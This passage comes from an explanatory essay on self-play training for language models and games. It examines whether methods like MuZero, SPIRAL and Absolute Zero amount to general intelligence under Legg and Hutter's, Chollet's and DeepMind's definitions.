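| GPQA-Diamond | 30.6 | 37.8 | 40.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 51.3 | 58.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |

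In the imitation control, the model was trained to copy 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. This produced more than half of the gain. Doubling the number of games left the average at 39.7%, so a shortage of examples does not explain why imitation fell behind self-play. When the researchers repeated the main experiment with three random seeds, the self-play average was again 44.5%, plus or minus half a point.

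Other controls replaced the copy of the model with a fixed opponent in Kuhn poker. Self-play in this one game gave an average of 43.4%, but training against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite gave 33.4% and training against Mistral-Small-3 gave 29.6%, both below the untrained model's score. Training against a random player collapsed. Liu and colleagues conclude that a fixed opponent teaches the model to exploit that opponent, while self-play keeps raising the difficulty. The model also won none of its early games against Gemini, so it had no successes to learn from, while in self-play one side wins almost every round. This may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference.

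To find out what carried over from poker to mathematics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the self-play model went through cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which is reasonable because few mathematics problems call for them. This shows that the model used similar methods in poker and mathematics, but it could have learned them from textbooks during pretraining.

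Some of the gains in other games probably came from learning to give moves in a usable form, not from better strategy. In Pig Dice, a game about when to stop rolling, the untrained model won 0.2% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash. After training only on tic-tac-toe, which has no dice, it won 97.6%. The ordinary instruction-trained version of the model also won 97.6%.

### Gains from random rewards

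The same doubt arises about mathematics. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to improve. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and on AIME 2025 the gains mostly disappeared.

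The review describes three rival explanations. The first is that clipping, a limit on how much each training step can change the model, may favour what the model already tends to do, which here is to reason in the style of computer code.

The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

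The third explanation is that stronger models in general can benefit from random rewards, since some models outside the Qwen family also improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to a prompt's wording and layout, which can substantially change its starting score. The three explanations propose different mechanisms, but each depends on properties the model had before this training.

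The prompt can affect the outcome of training even when the problem is meaningless. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on random tokens with random rewards, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper treats random-reward training as a way to find out what a model could already do.

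### Could this explain SPIRAL?

The suspicion is reasonable because SPIRAL's main model is a newer Qwen model. Liu and colleagues reply that training against a random player also provides partly random rewards, and it did not help. They draw the same conclusion from the smaller gains after training against Gemini.

This is useful evidence, but a model playing a random opponent can still win more often by playing better, so its reward isn't random. A closer test, which the published controls don't include, would keep the self-play but choose the winner by coin toss.

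Results from other models support the reply only in part. OctoThinker-8B, developed from a Llama model, gained 8 points, so the effect is not confined to Qwen. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2. An instruction-trained version of Qwen3-4B started from an average of roughly 74% and gained about one point, going by its individual test scores. A model that already scores well has less room to improve, but we would also expect small gains if self-play mainly brings out abilities that other training has already made usable.

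Another experiment combined self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems. Mathematics training alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0%. Adding self-play before the mathematics training raised the result to only 46.5%, and adding it afterward raised it to about 48%. We would expect the combined gains to be much larger if games and mathematics problems taught largely different skills, so the two kinds of training probably improve much the same skills.

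### What happened when others repeated it

*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reran SPIRAL with its official code as a baseline for its own method. The average on the same eight tests rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with the 10.5 originally reported. Minerva Math contributed half of the 4.4-point gain. The AIME 2024 score did not change, and the AMC 2023 score fell from 50% to 45%.

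The AMC drop is weak evidence because it amounts to only two problems, each worth 2.5 points. Feng and colleagues also seem to have used much less computation in their rerun. They report about 30 processor-hours of training, while the original took about 200 on faster hardware. Their result supports some gain from SPIRAL, but the size of that gain is uncertain.

In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained four models to imitate Qwen3-32B's play, then trained them further by self-play on SPIRAL's three games. The table gives average scores on 13 tests.

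| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 42.7% | 42.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% |

Self-play added between 0.2 and 1.9 points. This doesn't directly contradict SPIRAL, which began self-play from the untrained base model, whereas here imitation may already have produced most of the available improvement. But the teacher was a much larger model, so the large gains after imitation include reasoning that the teacher had learned elsewhere.

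GameSmith contributed 26 new games written by a language model. With these games and a new way of estimating advantage, self-play after imitation added 0.3 to 2.8 points. Variety also helped in the imitation stage. With the amount of play held constant, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1% after learning from 4 families of games and 63.5% after learning from 23. For Mistral-Nemo, however, reasoning problems that weren't games worked better than any of the games.

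Li and colleagues also tested whether the model only needed to learn the answer format. They kept the game prompts and final moves but removed the reasoning, and Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8%. So the written reasoning was essential, although this control also taught the model to answer without thinking first.

### A model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the game with programming problems. The same model writes each problem as the proposer and tries to solve it as the solver. A Python program runs the code to check that the problem is valid and the answer is correct.

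Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. For example, a program might remove duplicates from a list and sort what is left, turning [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The solver may have to predict that output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If s is the share of successful attempts, then:

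proposer's reward = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

proposer's reward = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if it succeeds in six. It receives nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty.

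After this training, the average mathematics score rose by 10.9 points for a general Qwen model with 7 billion weights and by 15.2 for the version specialized in code. Models that others had trained by reinforcement learning on existing code problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Larger models gained more overall, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

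"Zero Data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the new training stage. The models had already learned from a vast amount of text and code, and the code-specialized model improved more in mathematics despite a lower starting score. What a model learned in pretraining therefore strongly affects what it gains from self-play.

### Does self-play create the ability?

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

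1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 5% to 50%. With 100 independent attempts, the untrained model has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once, so the trained model's advantage almost disappears. Training has made the model more reliable at solving a problem it could already solve.

The Absolute Zero models followed this pattern. They did better than their base models with few attempts. The base models did better with many, but that difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play cannot lead to a solution that the base model gives zero probability.

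Taken literally, that limit excludes very little. MuZero's random starting network gives some probability to every legal move, so it could have played any brilliant game of Go before training. We still credit training with its skill, because the untrained network would practically never have played such a game. It is more useful to ask whether the base model could find a solution in a realistic number of attempts, and for many of the test problems it could.

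Reinforcement learning can sometimes go further. On the new arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, training with correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the level it had originally reached with 16 attempts. However, those problems had known answers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not achieve the same result. *SPICE* (2025) adds new information by having the model write its problems from a collection of documents. It reports gains of 5.7 to 11.9 points on four base models, but the models may have learned partly from the documents.

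### What MuZero did not have

SPIRAL and Absolute Zero, unlike MuZero, start from models already trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and written argument, and add a comparatively short period of self-play. Their gains beyond the training task are therefore evidence about the combination of pretraining and self-play.

Second, language models use text for every task. A model can write "consider each case" in a poker game and in an algebra problem, so training that makes this step more likely in poker can also affect algebra. MuZero's Go network takes board positions as input and outputs moves, so it cannot read an algebra problem.

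SPIRAL also differs from MuZero in not using search, but this difference is less basic. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used search to show a language model how alternative moves compare, which is closer to MuZero's training. With this training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 45% of its games in unfamiliar rule systems instead of 15%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. The transfer varied between models, and Qwen3-4B-Base still chose illegal moves in about a quarter of the positions.

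To measure what self-play contributes by itself, researchers would have to start a language model from random weights, as DeepMind did with MuZero. Such a model would produce meaningless text and almost never a legal move, so it would have hardly any games to learn from.

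## Definitions of general intelligence applied to MuZero

MuZero's chess player, trained through self-play, gained no ability outside chess. Whether MuZero still has general intelligence depends on the definition and on whether we apply it to a trained player or to the learning method.

### Legg and Hutter's sum over environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common. They concluded: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of attempts to define intelligence for any kind of agent, ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus.

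Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action based on everything the agent has observed, done and earned so far. The environment μ responds to these actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, counted from the first action. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

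K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for more. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

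Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8:

| Complexity | Weight | General learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.2 | 1 |

The general learner scores 0.2 × (0.125 + 0.03125 + 0.0039) = 0.032. The specialist scores 0.0039, about an eighth as much, even though it is perfect at the most complex task and the learner is mediocre at everything. But a specialist in the simplest environment would score 0.125, about four times the learner's score. The formula therefore rewards breadth only indirectly, because the full sum includes so many environments.

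Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue fails in all the others. They rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. The same applies to a trained MuZero chess player, because its weights are fixed and it can only play chess.

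### Restarts and the cost of learning

The learning method has a better claim to general intelligence. The formula treats each environment separately, so an agent is not penalized for having no memory of the others. In one possible test based on the formula, Legg and Hutter would reset the agent between environments to stop it from learning how the testers order them. Training from scratch for each game therefore does not in itself disqualify the method.

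Some definitions do not count MuZero as a general intelligence. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) requires a general intelligence to solve problems in different fields without retraining for each, so it classes AlphaZero as narrow AI. Its example of general intelligence is a program that learns chess and then applies its expertise to shogi. Legg and Hutter's formula would give no separate credit for such transfer.

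Slow learning lowers an agent's V, because V includes the lower rewards it receives while it is still learning. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then receives 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first agent has about 90 points and the second has 36. After 1,000 steps, the second is ahead by 936 to about 900. Which agent does better depends on how long the rewards last, and in the final formula this is determined by how each environment spreads its rewards over time.

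MuZero's main Atari runs took about five billion decisions per game. If an environment spread its reward evenly over 50 billion decisions, training would take up only a tenth of them. If it lasted only 100,000 decisions, as in Atari 100k, it would end when training had hardly begun. One of Legg and Hutter's examples rewards an agent for alternating between "up" and "down" but halves the reward at every step. After ten steps, less than 1% of the reward is left, so MuZero would earn about as much as random play.

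Legg and Hutter also warn that an agent may eventually succeed without much intelligence by trying a vast number of solutions. They do not penalize an agent for using more computing power, but they do consider how quickly it learns from data.

Self-play also makes the definition hard to apply. In the formula, an agent has a single stream of experience and its chess opponent is part of the environment, but MuZero trained on many games at once and chose the moves for both sides. To fit the definition, it would have to learn from its games against the opponent it was given, or practise inside its own learned model. We therefore cannot infer V from DeepMind's chess results.

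### Is MuZero one agent?

The symbol π stands for the same rule in every environment. MuZero meets this condition across the 57 Atari games because DeepMind used the same settings for all of them. But its researchers changed the input format, the discount and other settings between Atari and the board games. If those choices are not part of the agent, the sixty results belong to several agents.

One could put all the configurations into a single program that recognizes the type of game and picks the right one. Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings, so this program would count as one agent, and they would not penalize its built-in knowledge. But it would have no suitable configuration for tasks other than Atari games and the three board games. These other tasks make up nearly all of the sum, so the program's score would depend mostly on a general-purpose configuration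 that DeepMind's experiments did not include.

Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. K also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. In a language with a built-in command for running Atari games, those games would be very simple and so have large weights. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change how agents rank.

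A more practical option is to use fewer environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) keeps the formula but applies it to a class of games. MuZero would probably do much better on such a measure, but how general an ability the score measured would depend largely on the choice of games.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects the idea of a single scale for all possible agents. He argues that people, too, are specialized, since they are good at finding their way in two dimensions but helpless in four. He therefore measures intelligence over the kinds of task that matter to people, and asks how efficiently a system acquires new skills there. In simplified form:

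intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the new, relevant information it receives during training, which is not the same as practice time. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first 10 steps of a lesson and a slow learner needs all 100, Chollet counts 10 steps of experience for the fast learner and 100 for the slow one.

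Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is high if doing well in the test requires a very different program from the simplest one that would have done perfectly in training. The full formula also gives each task a value, which lets us combine skill at different tasks.

Here is an invented example with a difficulty of 0.5 for both learners:

quick learner: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.40

slow learner: 1.0 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 7.9) = 0.06

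The slow learner starts with less built-in knowledge and ends up more skilled, but it scores far lower because it needs much more information.

Chollet also distinguishes the system that learns, which he calls the "intelligent system", from the "skill program" it produces. His examples are an algorithm that trains networks to play games and a finished network for one game. In his terms, a trained MuZero Go player is a skill program, so it is a product of intelligence but has none of its own. He says a program that merely records an engineer's solution is like the ink and paper of a mathematical proof.

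In his formula, the learner also starts afresh on every task. Chollet calls this a simplification and says the definition could be extended to systems that keep learning throughout their lives. So, as with Legg and Hutter's definition, training MuZero separately on each game does not rule it out, and its learning method is what should be assessed.

### How much skill did the data buy?

Chollet's main complaint about game-playing AI is that a system can gain skill through enough practice without getting better at handling anything new. For example, a program could store a good action for each of a vast number of game situations and, in a new situation, use the action for the most similar one. With unlimited play, this program could master any video game, but it would still be useless in situations far from those it had stored.

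One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to win. Researchers later found similar weaknesses in KataGo.

The way DeepMind tested MuZero gives little evidence of generalization in Chollet's sense, even though MuZero does not work by looking up stored situations. DeepMind tested each agent on the game it had trained on. In Breakout, billions of frames of training probably cover almost every situation that can arise in the test, so the generalization difficulty is close to zero. Chollet's measure multiplies skill by that difficulty, so even a perfect score in Breakout would add very little. Positions in Go repeat much less often, so a Go agent has to generalize more, though always within the same rules.

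Chollet calls this local generalization. Broad generalization would mean handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the designers had not foreseen. Adding more games to a test does not show broad generalization if the designers know the games in advance, as they did with Atari. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to prevent designers from preparing for specific games.

### Two hours of practice against ten years

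The human testers had about two hours to learn each Atari game, while MuZero had more than ten years. One could object that this comparison is unfair to MuZero because the testers were adults, who could draw on millions of years of evolution and a lifetime of learning, and that a newborn would also do badly at Breakout after two hours.

We can estimate how much difference a lifetime of experience makes. A 25-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had 25 × 365 × 16 = 146,000 hours of it. The table compares this with the practice needed for one game and for the 26 games of Atari 100k.

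| Learner | Hours for one game | Hours for 26 games |
|---|---|---|
| Person, practice only | 2 | 52 |
| Person, including earlier life | 146,002 | 146,052 |
| MuZero | 92,600 | 2.4 million |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 926 | 24,100 |
| EfficientZero | 1.85 | 48 |

If we count the person's whole life as experience, MuZero needs less experience than the person to learn one game. It needs more for two or more games, because the person's earlier life counts only once. MuZero Reanalyze needs less experience than the person's total, even for all 26 games. EfficientZero needs slightly less time than the person's practice alone.

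The reply therefore shows that a simple comparison of hours is inadequate, but not that MuZero learns as efficiently as people, because most of a person's experience over 25 years is irrelevant to Atari. Chollet would count only the relevant part, such as learning that balls bounce and walls block the way. The fair figure for the person is somewhere between 2 and 146,002 hours, which is too wide a range to determine which learns more efficiently.

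Chollet also limits how much we can credit to evolution. Genes can pass on only a little information, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. The theory he follows lists four kinds of inborn knowledge: objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. People share much of this knowledge with other animals. It would help someone understand Breakout, but it doesn't include chess openings.

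Evolution has also shaped how people learn. Chollet does not penalize people for this, because a good way of learning is what he wants to measure. To be consistent, we should not penalize MuZero for its tree search either, at least where the search works equally well in every game. This weakens Marcus's objection that DeepMind built in too much. But Chollet admits that the line between inborn knowledge and an inborn way of learning is partly subjective.

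As newborns show, a low starting score is not evidence against intelligence. Legg and Hutter make a similar point when they ask whether a child, who learns quickly but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. But unlike MuZero, a child who has learned several games usually finds the next one easier.

EfficientZero makes even this difference less important, because it learns a game in two hours and so has little practice time left to save. It beat the human testers in 14 games with about as much practice as they had and without their knowledge of the everyday world. These games are the best evidence in favour of the learning method on Chollet's measure. However, EfficientZero's designers knew which games it would face, and the test again used the games it had practised.

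*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that learning a skill efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that our everyday idea of intelligence comes down to efficiency. If that doubt is right, a slow learner that eventually understood a great deal might still deserve to be called intelligent.

### Levels of AGI and comparison with skilled adults

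In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), a scale that grades systems by how well they perform compared with people and by whether they are narrow or general. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system has to match the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

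By these thresholds, AlphaZero is superhuman but narrow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists Go and shogi among tasks at which AI has convincingly shown superhuman performance. But three board games are a tiny part of what skilled adults can do, so AlphaZero does not reach even the lowest threshold for competence across most tasks.

Accounts of the scale differ on how to rate AlphaGo. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* rates it "Virtuoso", while *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) calls it superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. "Virtuoso" is the lower rating and would fit AlphaGo's one loss to Lee Sedol. Both accounts treat AlphaGo as narrow.

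Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks of a general system. A trained MuZero player cannot learn new skills, though the learning method can if someone supplies a game, a suitable input format and a reward. Even if we credit MuZero with every game it has mastered, it cannot read a letter or plan a journey, so it is narrow on their scale whether we assess a single player or the method.

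According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to assess agents, Morris and colleagues' scale rates systems by what they can do, not by how they do it, and treats generality as all or nothing. It would therefore not matter on this scale that MuZero learns differently from people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the all-or-nothing treatment and propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. A graded scale could show that AlphaZero's method works for more games than AlphaGo's without either being classed as general.

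*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on Levels of AGI, replaces the single label with a profile of abilities. It argues that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare AI reliably with people, so it sets out a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should be able to match. A MuZero player might do well on planning, at least within its own game, but it would score nothing on abilities that depend on language. The profile would therefore show where MuZero falls short, which the label "narrow" does not.

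### The argument that reward is enough

The best argument that MuZero is generally intelligent rests on its use of reinforcement learning (RL), not on how many games it plays. The argument comes from David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero. Silver summed up his view as "AI = RL" in his 2015 slides, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, developed this into the hypothesis that intelligence and all its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward", as quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022).

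Applied to MuZero, the argument runs as follows:

1. A reward signal can express any goal an intelligent agent might have.
2. In a rich enough environment, an agent needs perception, memory, planning and the other abilities we associate with intelligence to earn a high reward.
3. A powerful enough learning method can acquire these abilities by trial and error.
4. MuZero is an early version of such a method, since it learned very different games from their rewards.

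If all this is true, the learning method is where to look for general intelligence. A system that can play only chess would not count against the method's generality, because chess is the only environment the system has learned in. The same kind of method would produce a system with broader abilities in a richer environment.

Games provide some evidence that many separate skills can develop from a single goal. Nobody programmed MuZero to treat a queen as worth more than a knight or an exposed king as dangerous, but it had to learn to evaluate such positions to win at a superhuman level. In the chess variants, AlphaZero's networks learned to value the pieces differently under different rules.

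### Can one number express every goal?

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the idea that a single number can represent everything an agent should care about. Silver and his co-authors had argued that one reward can combine several goals by giving each a weight. They regarded methods that keep the goals separate as solutions for special cases.

Suppose a delivery robot should be both fast and safe, and that each counts for half of its reward. A fast, reckless trip might score 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for safety, and a careful one 0.5 for each:

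reckless trip: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

careful trip: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

The robot has no reason to prefer the careful trip, though its owner probably would. The owner could choose a better formula, but would have to anticipate the problem. If the owner's priorities changed later, a robot trained only on the combined reward might need retraining. MuZero has a simpler version of this problem in chess. It has learned only to win, so it could not lose on purpose to encourage a child, which Marcus pointed out human players can do.

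*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* examines a related claim by Richard Sutton, that maximizing a sum of rewards can capture all goals and purposes. The paper sets out the conditions a goal has to satisfy for the claim to hold. These conditions pose little problem for MuZero, since winning at chess is easy to express as a reward, but they matter more in moving from games to general intelligence, where many goals are vague or conflict with one another.

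### From rewards in principle to learning in practice

Even if a reward could express every goal, the learner would still have to find out how to earn it. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that reward maximization has been shown to work only in a limited class of applications, and that it is insufficient both for explaining intelligence and for building effective, safe and robust agents.

The reward in Montezuma's Revenge adequately expresses the goal, and an agent that maximized it would have to explore, remember and plan. MuZero scored zero because it never found the first reward. Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that a better method would succeed, and other agents did score points in that game. But then the hypothesis implies only that some learning method would be enough, which is no reason to think that MuZero is that method.

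A richer environment would not necessarily make MuZero's players broader. Training on a huge variety of tasks enabled one agent, AdA, to adapt to new ones. But joint training on 26 Atari games lowered UniZero's average score because the games interfered with one another. Variety seems to help only if the network and the training can make use of it.

Games also have several features that make self-play unusually effective:

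- The program knows for certain who has won.
- It can start again after every mistake, at almost no cost.
- It can play millions of games much faster than people could.
- Its opponent improves at the same rate as it does.

In medical treatment, results may take years and may be hard to interpret, and a doctor can't start over with a patient as MuZero can with a game. A learned model such as MuZero's might reduce the need for real trials, but it is least accurate in situations that are rare in its training data.

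Self-play in games is therefore strong evidence that a learner can go far beyond human skill without human examples if it has a clear reward and enough practice. The results do not show that the skill carries over to another task, or that the method would work where rewards are unclear and mistakes have serious consequences.

### Learning from experience instead of human text

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) extends the argument to AI in general, predicting that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience. According to *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025), the essay builds on AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems. AlphaProof takes the approach beyond games, but a computer can check whether a formal proof is correct, just as it can check the result of a game.

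Silver and Sutton credit language models with "a sweeping level of generality", which came from training on human data. This complicates the use of MuZero as evidence for the argument, because learning without human examples has so far produced great depth in single games, while the broadest systems have learned from human text. In the experiments on self-play for language models, the gains in mathematics also depended on the models' earlier training on text.

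According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, the agents that Silver and Sutton have in mind would also keep adapting over months or years instead of training once. MuZero can't do that because it restarts from random weights for every game. Silver's 2015 slides already set the goal of "a single agent which can solve any human-level task". By that standard, MuZero is at most a component of what he wants to build.

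Silver left Google DeepMind in late 2025 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He considers language models fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge. The company aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch report *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker* says the company has raised $1.1 billion and is valued at $5.1 billion, with Nvidia, Google and a British state fund among the investors. Silver said that if the project succeeds, it will be a breakthrough comparable to Darwin's.

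*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Ineffable Intelligence had hired several DeepMind veterans, including Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the machine-discovered learning rule Disco57. The funding and the new staff show that experienced people take the argument seriously, but they are not evidence that it is right. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the company had no product when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power in June.
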